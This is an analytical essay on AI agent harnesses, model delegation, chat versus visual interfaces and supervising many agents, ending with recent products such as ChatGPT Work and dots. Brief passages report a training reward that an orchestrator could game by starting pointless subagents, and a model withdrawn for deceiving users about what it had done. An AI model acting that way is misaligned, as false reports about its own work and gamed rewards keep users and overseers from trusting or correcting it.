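The adapter's two features only give the model access to its own earlier thinking and contain no advice about how to play, yet they make a difference of 36 points even at maximum effort. More reasoning narrows the gap (apart from the odd result with no reasoning), perhaps because a model that thinks longer can work out again some of what it has lost. The run at maximum effort cost about $17,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 without it.

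These scores are a fair measure of progress only when they come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. That is still a huge improvement in the model, but a good deal of the 99.9% came from memory.

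Under its testing policy, the ARC Prize Foundation also leaves web search and code execution off by default. Other systems can appear on the separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* if they are general-purpose and reproducible. The foundation also runs a competition for systems built specifically for the games. These rules make sense for a test of models, but someone choosing a product would want the score for the model with its harness, because customers get the two together.

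Models can also write task-specific software for themselves. When the foundation gave Astra a place to run code, Astra built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program that found routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that the agent improves as it plays. On two earlier games, this harness was nearly as efficient as a hand-crafted one. So better models may not reduce the amount of software around them. Models may instead write that software themselves for a single task, which would hurt companies that sell it.

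### Asking a model to delegate

Brilliantov and colleagues also tested delegation, on 14 of their competitions. The single agent won medals 55.7% of the time. The rate was 45.2% when it could start subagents and was encouraged to, 52.4% for three copies working separately on the same machine, and 33.3% for three copies that could message one another. Only the drop for the copies that could message one another is clearly larger than chance would explain.

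Part of the problem was that the system did not always pick its best submission. The best submissions from the copies that exchanged messages would have beaten 69% of human entries on average, but the ones it picked beat 59%. Using more agents produces more candidates, which helps only if something can identify the best one.

These agents delegated because a prompt encouraged them to. A more ambitious approach lets the model call other models from inside a program and decide when to do so. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) does this for very long inputs. If a user supplies a thousand documents, the harness stores them as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the text's length, its beginning and a way to access it. The model then writes code to look through the text. That code can include a loop that sends each document to another model with a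 question, stores the answers and combines them. A three-line loop can start thousands of delegated tasks, whereas an ordinary agent has to write out each one in words.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the model could reach the text through code but couldn't call other models, which makes it possible to separate the effect of access from the effect of delegation. In the table, GPT-5 is the main model and GPT-5-mini answers its calls.

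| Test | GPT-5 alone | Text reached through code | Code and calls to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (questions about 1,000 documents) | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| CodeQA (questions about a large body of code) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| OOLONG (answers that depend on nearly every line) | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (answers that depend on nearly every pair of lines) | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

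On the first two tests, access accounts for nearly all of the gain. GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit in its context window. OpenCode, a general coding agent, scored 94.0 there with GPT-5 when it received the documents as a file, so that task didn't need a recursive design. Delegation matters on OOLONG, where the model has to read and label almost every line, which code can't do by searching for keywords. OpenCode scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs.

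GPT-5.2, a later model, still needed help to delegate well. On a set of long reasoning problems, it scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model, but its score on the maths problems in the set fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added written hints about how to break up the problems, the maths score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. Hand-written guidance therefore still helped with a task the model hadn't learned to do.

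A model can learn to work recursively quite quickly. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of a much larger model working this way. Its scores on the four tests in the table rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast, although the examples came from unrelated tasks. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also reports that the skill carries over to new kinds of problem.

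Models don't automatically stop delegating at the right point, though. Wang (2026) repeated the experiment with two other open models in *Think, But Don't Overthink*. One level of calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning, but allowing those calls to make further calls reduced accuracy, and running time could rise from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. GPT-5 had gained from a second and third level on OOLONG-Pairs, so the right depth seems to depend on the model and the task. A company that lets a model decide how much to delegate has to teach it to account for the added time and possible loss of accuracy.

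### How ToolOrchestra puts a price on delegation

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained a small model at NVIDIA to call larger ones. Their orchestrator has 8 billion parameters and can use web search, a code runner, specialised models for maths and programming, and general models such as GPT-5. Training goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator receives a task with an answer that software or another model can check. It also receives a statement of what the user cares about, such as low cost or keeping searches on the user's own machine. Su and colleagues vary the available tools and their prices from task to task, so the orchestrator can't simply learn one favourite.
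2. It attempts the task several times. In each attempt it reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, for up to 50 turns.
3. Software records whether the attempt solved the task, how much money and time it took, and how often it used each tool. It then rescales each measure from 0 (the worst or lowest value in the group of attempts) to 1 (the best or highest).
4. An attempt that fails gets a reward of zero. An attempt that succeeds gets *R* = Σ *p*ₖ*m*ₖ, where *m*ₖ is a rescaled measure and *p*ₖ is the weight that the user gives it.
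5. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group by calculating *A* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation. It makes the choices in attempts with a positive *A* more likely and the choices in the others less likely.

Suppose a user gives a weight of 1 to solving the task, 0.4 to low cost and 0 to the other measures, and the orchestrator makes four attempts.

| Cost | Solved? | Cost, rescaled | *R* | *A* |
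|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | No | 1.00 | 0 | −1.69 |
| $0.20 | Yes | 0.75 | 1.30 | +0.90 |
| $0.40 | Yes | 0.25 | 1.10 | +0.50 |
| $0.50 | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | +0.30 |

The cheapest attempt gets no reward because it failed, and even the most expensive success gets some encouragement. If the 10-cent attempt had also succeeded, all four attempts would have the same score for solving the task, and the formula sets a measure to zero when it doesn't vary. Only cost would then affect the rewards, which would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The 50-cent attempt would have an *A* of −1.26, so training would discourage it instead of encouraging it. The orchestrator therefore learns to spend money on tasks it often fails and to save money on tasks it can already do.

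The trained orchestrator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, and cost an average of 9 cents a question across this test and one other. The untrained version of the same small model, with the same tools, scored 30.6% and cost 28 cents. GPT-5, with only search and code, scored 35.1% and cost 30 cents. The trained orchestrator was therefore only 2 points more accurate than GPT-5, but it cost less than a third as much.

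GPT-5 was surprisingly bad at coordinating other models. When Su and colleagues gave it the full set of models, its score fell from 35.1% to 21.2% because it kept passing work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Evidently, a model in 2025 could be good at a task without being good at assigning it. Labs have since had over a year to train their strongest models to delegate, so newer models may well not have this particular problem.

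### Training a swarm

Moonshot AI trains a general model to start copies of itself. Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, explain that when a group of agents gets something wrong, it's hard to tell whether the orchestrator gave bad orders or a subagent carried them out badly. They avoid this problem by using fixed earlier versions of the model as subagents and training only the orchestrator. Its reward has three parts:

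*r* = λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The performance term depends on the quality of the final answer. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because without it the model tended to end up doing all the work itself. The orchestrator could then earn reward by starting lots of pointless subagents, so the finish term rewards completed subtasks. The Kimi Team gradually reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so only performance counts by the end of training.

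The Kimi Team limit the time the work takes, measured in steps. For each stage, they add the orchestrator's own steps to those of its slowest subagent. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage counts as 31 steps, although the agents took 53 in total. Sharing the work evenly among the subagents would reduce the count to 19, while adding seven more subagents that each took 10 steps would not change it. ToolOrchestra counts the dollar cost of every call, whereas this method counts extra computation only if it makes the stage take longer.

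On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts at once, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* model card lists 60.6% for one agent, 74.9% for one agent with better context management, and 78.4% for the swarm. The single agent with better context management therefore achieved roughly four fifths of the swarm's improvement without any subagents.

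Training a model to run subagents in parallel doesn't guarantee that the subagents will save time. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that Kimi K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other model tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer, saved at least as much time. Subagents that repeat one another's work or wait for one another add to the number running but don't save time.

### What each camp could still claim

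If models learn to orchestrate other systems, both camps will have been partly right. Those who expect one general model could say that training had taken over another job from engineers, which would fit Doria's essay and the bitter lesson. Users could make one request to one model and wouldn't need to buy a product that divides up the work. Those who expect coordinated systems could answer that many systems still do the work and the model only manages them.

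The scoring rule would classify some very similar designs differently. Kimi's subagents count as agents, so a job that Kimi K2.5 divides among them counts as the work of a multi-agent system. NVIDIA's orchestrator calls GPT-5 for a single answer, as it would a search engine, so it counts as one agent with very capable tools.

Companies that build applications but have no model of their own would keep the advantage of being able to choose whichever model is best or cheapest for each part of a job. A lab has little reason to train its model to send work to a competitor, and GPT-5 favoured a smaller model from the same lab even when better models were available. The size of this advantage depends on how much the leading models differ, and a customer who is happy with a single lab's models may not care.

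The surrounding software seems unlikely to disappear, contrary to the strongest claim of the one-model camp. OpenAI gave METR (2026) a guide to setting up the Codex harness when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and updated that harness again when it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has one of the strongest models and evidently still finds its harness worth improving. However, it seems likely that the software will become more general and that the labs will own most of it.

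All of these experiments scored finished work, and nobody had to watch, correct or approve anything along the way, so the results don't settle how much of the work a user needs to see.

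## Whether conversation is enough as an interface

In 1997, 25 years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab argued at two conferences about how much of a computer's work people need to see. Shneiderman wanted people to work directly on visible objects, using controls whose effects they could predict. Maes wanted software agents that would learn what people liked and act for them. Many of today's arguments about chat were already in their debate, although neither of them was defending chat.

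### Shneiderman and Maes

Shneiderman called his approach direct manipulation. The user points at things on the screen, each action is small and easy to undo, and the display responds within a tenth of a second. His best example in the published debate, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and the plot showed at a glance that many cases had gone well over. His team also saw some odd lines and took them for a bug, but the lines represented people whom police in one county had brought in for drug possession on the same day. Nobody had asked about drug raids, and Shneiderman doubted that a programmer could build an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice by looking.

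He cared even more about responsibility. People who understand and control a system are willing to take responsibility for what they do with it, and he worried that talk of intelligent agents would let users blame the computer.

Maes argued that past a certain point, a busy person has to delegate. The Web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, she said, and its users, many of them untrained, had more and more to keep track of. Her group had built agents that sold second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months to sell it, and the agent would negotiate with other people's agents. She said a better interface wouldn't remove the need to delegate, since she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

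By the end of their debate, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on quite a lot. Maes said that agents complement good visual interfaces, and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight, as long as what people see stays predictable. Maes thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right, so she worked on problems where a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, would do little harm.

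Shneiderman also said that natural language had not been a success as an interface, which looks badly wrong now. But the arguments for delegating work to agents don't show that chat is enough. Someone who wants an agent to do January's accounts may still want to see the result in a table.

### The case against the empty box

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Unbundling AI* (2023), argued that language might be the wrong interface even to an AGI. An empty box gives people no indication of what to type. Evans compared it to Excel, whose endless grid could in principle do anything, so the program opens with suggested templates. Each template is also a document that the user can see, edit and build on. Someone using a language model in 2023 had to send a request, look at the result and try again, which Evans likened to playing Battleship. He thought that learning special phrases to get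 better results was a return to the typed commands that graphical interfaces had replaced.

In *Building AI products* (2024), Evans described asking ChatGPT about applying for an Indian visa. Most of the points in its answer were partly or completely wrong. He blamed the product as well as the model, because nothing on the screen indicated that this was a poor question to ask. A narrower product can make its purpose clear through its controls. For example, people who see a form with fields for a brand and a target audience would know not to ask it about appendicitis. He therefore expected general models to reach people inside specific tools, as electric motors do inside drills and washing machines.

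Evans's complaints about accuracy are now out of date. Chat products have also partly addressed his complaint about editing, since OpenAI's Canvas and Anthropic's Artifacts put a document beside the conversation. But his claim about AGI doesn't depend on either problem. Someone planning a kitchen may not know that she dislikes having an island until she sees one in the plan. Even an assistant that answers every question correctly couldn't learn that preference through conversation alone, so she needs a plan she can look at and rearrange.

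Text is also slow to check, as Karpathy argued. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5 (238 words a minute). At that reading speed, the owner of a small firm would need 12 minutes to read a 20-word sentence about each of her 147 transactions. In a table sorted by status, she could find the six discrepancies in seconds.

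*The Keyhole Effect* (2026), a paper on data analysis, proposes that people say what they want in words and then adjust the result by hand. Someone who asks why a company lost so many customers in May would get a chart with an adjustable date range and a menu of regions. The chart would stay in place, so they wouldn't have to remember earlier figures while looking at later ones.

The writer and programmer Paul Ford goes further in Ftrain's *The Infinite Command Line*. He asks what the world would look like with dozens of AI processes running at once, some drawing pictures or reading web pages and others writing small programs that then wait for input of their own. These processes wouldn't take turns the way people do in a conversation. Ford suspects chat came first because an interface that takes an input and returns an output is the easiest to build around a slow new technology. Like Karpathy,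 he compares chat to the command line.

The historical comparison is weaker than the thought experiment. Command lines did give way to windows and mice, and Siri and Alexa didn't become the main way people use computers. But Evans points out that Alexa could answer only the questions that someone had built an answer for by hand. Its failure is therefore poor evidence about an assistant that can do most of what people ask.

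### What a better assistant could do without

People don't need a control panel to work with a human assistant, who asks when something is unclear, works out what they probably want, and starts on things nobody mentioned. A capable enough AI could do the same, and people would then need less interface as it improved. For example, it could notice the duplicate $234 payment, check the supplier's invoices and ask the owner whether to request a refund. She wouldn't have to think of what to type, because the assistant would have started the conversation. Evans raised a similar possibility in 2024, writing that language models might move up through every layer of software and leave no room for products that wrap them in buttons, though he didn't think they could do it yet.

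Many controls exist only because somebody has to operate the software. Hao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chat and Clicks*, watched nine people use two unfamiliar data tools and recorded 159 points at which they got stuck. In 40 cases people didn't know what something on the screen was, and in 31 they couldn't find what they were looking for. One person couldn't find the button that starts training a neural network. Someone who had handed the whole job to an AI wouldn't have to deal with these problems.

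Hao and colleagues then compared having an AI do a task with having it help a person do it. Twelve people did four tasks with ChatGPT in a side panel and four with a browser extension that highlighted controls and added explanations in the page. The autonomous agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser attempted each of the eight tasks six times. The agent was fastest, but only 38 of its 48 answers were right. People using the chat panel got 44 of 48 right, in an average of 242 seconds. With help inside the page, they got all 48 right, in an average of 182 seconds, though the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of help wasn't statistically significant.

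The chat panel usually gave sensible advice, but people had to find the controls it described. When asked to identify the most fuel-efficient car, some made a long chart, failed to sort it and chose the best car from the part they could see. A more reliable agent would solve this problem. Hao and colleagues also noticed that some people accepted a wrong answer from the panel because its explanation was so detailed, which a more reliable agent wouldn't fix.

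Delegating doesn't always save time, either. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students 16 small jobs in a web publishing system, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the ordinary pages, another also had an AI assistant, and a third had the assistant and instructions to rely on it as much as possible. The assistant significantly reduced clicking and scrolling, but the groups took about the same time, including the time spent writing requests, waiting for the assistant and checking its work. The assistant ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, so a better one might have saved more time.

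The students weren't significantly more reluctant to delegate deletions than harmless tasks. Differences between individuals explained about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. If people differ that much, a company that wants to serve them all has good reason to keep both the chat box and the buttons.

Better AI probably reduces the need for controls faster than the need for views. A good assistant would describe only the six discrepancies among the 147 transactions. The owner could read that in half a minute, but she would have to trust the assistant about the other 141. She may be happy to do so, as Maes was with her mechanic. An auditor wouldn't be, and an accountant who signs the accounts probably shouldn't be. How much people need to see therefore depends on who is responsible for the AI's mistakes and how serious they are, as well as on how often it makes them.

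Linus Lee (thesephist) thinks that interfaces will matter more as AI improves. He argues that people without the right interface to a superhuman intelligence will be as powerless as a mathematician without modern notation. This is convincing for people who want to understand a result, but less so for those who only want to use it, since people cross bridges every day without reading the engineers' calculations.

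### Experiments with generated interfaces

An assistant could also build a view whenever one would help. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with Claude 3.7. The model lists what the user needs, plans the screens and how each part should respond to clicks, and then writes the code. It scores the result against criteria written for that question and tries again if the score is too low, for up to five rounds. The researchers recruited 428 people to compare these interfaces with ordinary chat replies to 100 questions.

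Google released similar work in November 2025. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model build a web page for each of 92 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare models. Raters compared these pages with formatted text replies and with pages that Google hired web developers to make.

| Generated interface compared with | Prefer generated | Prefer the other | No preference |
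|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 chat, test questions (Chen and colleagues) | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o chat, test questions (Chen and colleagues) | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| Chat, people's own questions (Chen and colleagues) | 51% | 41% | 8% |
| Formatted text (Leviathan and colleagues) | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| Human expert's page (Leviathan and colleagues) | 35% | 50% | 15% |

People clearly like generated interfaces, but the highest figures overstate how much. Claude wrote the 100 test questions, many of which asked for something interactive. Chen and colleagues also removed the interactive content that Claude had attached to 26% of its chat replies, so they compared the generated interfaces with a plainer product than Claude's users had. When 76 people asked 380 of their own questions, the generated interfaces' lead over chat shrank to about ten points.

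People also preferred the generated interfaces partly for their looks. They judged them more attractive than GPT-4o's replies by 80% to 13%, but more efficient by only 54% to 41%. People who commented on credibility mostly favoured the generated version, even though many thought both answers were reasonable. A polished page could therefore make people more confident in a wrong answer.

Google's raters saw finished pages, so they never experienced the minute or two that each page can take to generate. But the pages were improving quickly. On the LMArena prompts, 29% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's pages contained errors, and none of Gemini 3's did. The web developers still did better than the model. Nobody would hire a developer to explain fractals to one person, so for a question like that, a generated page only has to be better than text. But a company can easily afford a developer for a screen that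 thousands of accountants use every day.

None of these comparisons measured whether people got more done, and the experiments that did are smaller. In *TaskArtisan* (2026), people analysed data either in a chat or with small tools that a model generated for them. Ten of 12 finished every step with the tools and seven of 12 did in the chat, but that difference could easily be chance. With the tools, people spent longer setting up the analysis but significantly less time on repeated steps. The total time was 25 minutes with the tools and 22 with chat, which was also not a significant difference. Generated tools may therefore help mostly when someone will repeat a task.

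*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) measured how many exchanges people needed to complete a task. Six reviewers completed the same tasks through text or through a generated interface, with 300 interactions of each kind. Tasks took an average of 3.4 exchanges through text and 1.2 through the interface. However, the researchers used only tasks for which the interface had already worked in earlier sessions. Fewer exchanges also don't necessarily mean less effort, because one submitted form can contain the answers to several questions.

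Together, the experiments support putting a chart or table beside the conversation, but they don't show that people need a separate product to get one. Kilpatrick expected AGI to come with a lot of "UI complexity", and a general assistant could generate much of that itself. Predictability may be the best remaining argument for a fixed interface. An accountant who approves entries every day wants the approve button in the same place each time, and a model that builds a new screen for every request might move it. It helps a little that Google's system could keep colours and fonts consistent when instructed.

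### Twenty agents and one supervisor

A person supervising several agents needs other views besides a chat, even if every agent is easy to talk to, because a chat shows messages in the order they arrive. Suppose agent 7 asks a question, and agents 3 and 12 then send long reports. The question scrolls out of sight and agent 7 sits idle. If four agents are waiting for permission, a reply of "yes" doesn't make clear which of them may go ahead. A queue sorted by urgency, with an approve button on each request, solves both problems.

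Programmers who run several coding agents already have trouble keeping track of them. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly do this, most often with three agents at a time. They often found that an agent had stopped to ask a question that nobody had seen. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that most of its engineers could comfortably manage three to five sessions. Beyond this they forgot which session was doing what, and human attention became the bottleneck. The company responded by controlling the agents from an issue board, which shows each task and its status.

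Researchers in robotics worked out the arithmetic two decades ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), estimated how many robots one person can run:

*F* = (*I* + *N*) / *I*

Here *I* is the time a person spends on a robot each time it needs attention, and *N* is how long the robot can then work acceptably by itself. Suppose twenty agents each work for an hour and then need a 6-minute review before they can start something new. One supervisor can keep *F* = (60 + 6) / 6 = 11 agents busy. Reviewing all twenty takes 120 minutes, so in each round an agent works for 60 minutes, is reviewed for 6 and waits for the other 54. The nine extra agents therefore add no output. To keep all twenty busy, the supervisor would have to finish each review in just over three minutes.

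| Minutes per review | Agents one person can keep busy | Time to review twenty results | Results reviewed in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 1 hour | 160 |
| 6 | 11 | 2 hours | 80 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 hours | 32 |
| 109 | 1.6 | 36 hours | 4.4 |

Agents that work longer don't remove this limit. If they could work unattended for four hours and each review still took 15 minutes, one person could keep 17 of them busy instead of five, but could still review only 32 results a day. Each result might contain more work, but it would probably take longer to review too.

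The 109-minute figure comes from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, in which experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to assess a model's attempt. Twenty such tasks would take one expert about 17 working days to do and four and a half to review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) points out that if experts review everything, this work can go at most about 3.7 times as fast (404 / 109), even if the AI finishes instantly. The experts were grading for a test, so people checking work on their own projects may be quicker.

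However, the formula leaves out the effort of switching between agents, which grows with their number. Olsen and Wood later tested a version of the formula with simulated robots in *Fan-out*. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), they found diminishing returns beyond about eight robots per person.

A better interface can raise the limit. Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which coding tasks can run at the same time, logs what each agent does and shows on a dashboard which ones need attention. Sixteen developers worked on six short tasks with the tool and six without it. With the tool, they completed tasks 63% faster, and the average number of agents they ran at once peaked at 3.3 instead of 2.3. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect the agents. The gain in real projects could also be much smaller, because the experiment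 didn't require them to review code, the work that takes up the time in the table.

People may also review badly even when they can see the work clearly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers skim, treat an agent's plan as a record of what it did, and take passing tests as a sign that the code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected the results but often missed hidden defects because they never produced the evidence that would have exposed them. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval can lead people to approve by reflex. An approve button beside each of several hundred entries could therefore make a person responsible for all of them without making the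 entries more accurate.

The alternative is to review less. Suppose 10% of results contain a serious error and a careful review catches 80% of those errors. Someone who reviews all twenty results will miss an average of 0.4 errors. If a better model makes serious errors in only 2.5% of results, she can review five of the twenty at random and still miss an average of 0.4. With 15-minute reviews, that takes 75 minutes instead of five hours. This supports the view that people will need less interface as AI improves. But she would have to know the error rate had fallen, and she could only learn that from careful reviews. Someone who has to sign for every item can't review only a sample.

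She could also delegate the supervision to an orchestrator, which would watch the twenty agents and message her only when it needed a decision. A conversation might then be enough, as it often is for a manager with a good deputy. But she would be relying on the orchestrator to identify which decisions she should make, and she would still want a proper view of any decision she had to justify to someone else.

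## What companies have built and what people use

OpenAI is the most useful company to follow because it owns the leading chat assistant and has tried most of the alternatives. In February 2026 it released a control panel for running several agents at once. By December it was offering ordinary subscribers a single agent that works in the background and sends them messages.

### From the Codex app to ChatGPT Work

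OpenAI launched a desktop app that served as a control panel for Codex, its coding agent. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches Codex app*, it let people run agents on different projects at the same time, automate repetitive tasks and monitor the agents' work. OpenAI said that more than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month.

Users of the app often coordinated its agents themselves, although it looks like an orchestrated product. If a programmer asks one agent to work on the payment page and another to work on the search box, each job still has a single agent behind a rich interface. A job involves several agents only when its agent starts subagents. The programmer also chose the model, as a router would, since OpenAI recommended one model for coding and another for analysis and writing.

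In April OpenAI added agents powered by Codex to ChatGPT. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a team builds an agent once and then shares it. Colleagues can then use ChatGPT or Slack to ask it to prepare a report or reply to messages.

On 7 June, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was planning its largest overhaul of ChatGPT, to turn it into a "super app" with coding tools and agents. One senior employee told the newspaper, "Chat is dead." PYMNTS's *OpenAI Declares Chat Dead in Shift to Super App* (2026) summarises the story, which drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees.

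That remark seems to mean only that OpenAI was giving up on a chatbot that just answers questions. Thibault Sottiaux, who used to run Codex and now oversees OpenAI's core product, told the Financial Times that the company was working towards "your own personal agent", which would help with everything in a person's private life and work. People could still use such an agent by talking to it. His plan is closer to the forecast of one general assistant than to Kilpatrick's "ton of UI complexity".

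OpenAI overhauled ChatGPT on 9 July. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project, using a person's apps and files, and produce finished spreadsheets, slides and documents. The desktop app now combined Chat, Work and Codex on every plan, including the free one, and replaced a separate Codex app that had lasted five months. OpenAI also began retiring its web browser, Atlas, and moved browsing into the ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension.

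One of OpenAI's examples resembles the small firm's January accounts. Its own finance team uses Work to find source data, move it into a spreadsheet, reconcile it, make slides and verify the results. OpenAI says that closing the month and forecasting now take hours instead of days, but it sells the product and gave no error rate. Users can follow the work, change its direction and approve important actions. Another feature has a model review important actions in connected tools before they happen, which can be worthwhile when errors would do serious harm.

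Many people found the arrangement confusing, partly because "Work" differed between devices. On the web and on phones it ran in the cloud, while in the desktop app it could also use local files. At launch, cloud conversations didn't appear in the desktop app, and desktop conversations stayed on the computer where they began. The day after launch, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation and said it failed to clarify the product.

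That confusion is weak evidence against rich interfaces. People were confused about where their work was, and a table or a progress view doesn't cause that. The more likely cause is that OpenAI had combined several existing products into one in a few months.

### How dots work

On 29 September, OpenAI announced dots, agents that stay on between conversations. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quotes Altman comparing them to "the cool versions of what we all watched in movies growing up".

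Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own computer in the cloud. Voorhees (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Dots*, a review from the first week, that this computer is a virtual Linux machine and that the dot can't use anything else at first. If a task requires something more, such as the user's calendar, the dot asks for permission. Voorhees found that these requests came at a sensible pace and didn't feel like interruptions. The user decides what the dot may do without asking, and can also let it operate a Mac.

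People use OpenAI's dots through ChatGPT. Dots also work with Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026). In late October, OpenAI began letting Pro subscribers in the US text their dot. It has the same memory and connected apps over text as it does in ChatGPT. The dot can send the first message, but it can only text its owner.

In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December, a dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy, messages the owner, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. The Codex app showed this kind of activity on the screen, but dots mostly hide it behind a conversation again.

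The technology journalist Casey Newton gave his dot harder tasks over a week. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of a report in his newsletter Platformer, describes how the dot turned down a radio request that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped with paperwork for an insurance broker, which meant tracking down the lease and looking up other details in budget files and on city websites. These tasks are a good example of what a general agent with a text box can do, because a designer would be unlikely to build a form for that combination.

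Newton was more impressed with dots than with the rival agents he had tried. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, calls the reception generally positive and writes that her own dot's unprompted observations turned her from a sceptic into a believer. These are a few journalists' impressions, though, and they don't show how often dots fail.

Failures could also be hard to see in a product like this, because the user may look only at its report of the finished work. That makes a false report particularly dangerous. The day before the launch, OpenAI had announced that it was scrapping a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Altman and other executives stressed that dots would use the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned.

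### One dot or several

A notable complaint about dots is that each person could have only one. Voorhees used his all day, so the conversation grew long and mixed several subjects, and he couldn't search it. Messages scrolled out of sight, as they do for someone supervising several agents, even though he had only one. He could also connect the dot to only one Mac at a time, which was awkward because he had three.

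OpenAI answered that one dot is enough because Astra is a strong generalist and makes specialised agents unnecessary. This applies the one-model argument to a product. Voorhees accepted the point about ability but still wanted several dots, so that he could run large projects in parallel, watch each one separately and keep personal tasks apart from work.

Voorhees also doubted that OpenAI limited people to one dot as a matter of principle. The rival Grok Bot was popular for its multi-agent approach, and OpenAI told him that it planned to allow several dots. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, also expected people to control several soon. Voorhees suspected that OpenAI was mainly afraid of running out of server capacity. This fits with what Altman told Ortiz. He said that dots need a lot of computation and that OpenAI wanted to learn how people would use them.

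Voorhees worked around the limit by moving any idea that grew into a full project to a separate Codex conversation and having his dot manage it. He still talked only to the dot, which had become an orchestrator. He would like OpenAI to let a head dot coordinate teams of other dots.

OpenAI has already built something similar into ordinary chat. Since mid-October, GPT-6 Pro in the Chat tab has been able to use several agents in parallel on different parts of a task. Users can follow the agents' progress in the conversation and open a completed task to see what an agent did. GPT-6 Pro, one of the most expensive options in ChatGPT, therefore belongs in the bottom-left cell of the two-question table (many agents behind one conversation).

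Conversation alone hasn't been quite enough for dots, either. One early user found that a single thread became unmanageable. On 2 December, nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI added an activity view beside the thread that shows a dot's background work and lets the user monitor, stop or redirect it. This is roughly what one would expect from the arguments about supervision.

### Anthropic, Meta, Google and Cursor

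Anthropic started from the same point as OpenAI but made a different choice. In January, three weeks before the Codex app came out, it released Cowork to bring the abilities of its coding agent, Claude Code, to other office work. In *The Claude Cowork product guide* (2026), Anthropic complains that most AI tools are conversational, so people still have to turn answers into documents or spreadsheets by hand.

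Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show Cowork moving closer to chat. In March, subscribers could direct it from their phones through one persistent thread. In July it reached the web and mobile apps, and when Claude needs a decision from the user, the question goes to their phone (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*). On 16 September Anthropic began making everything in Cowork available from any conversation, "without choosing a mode first".

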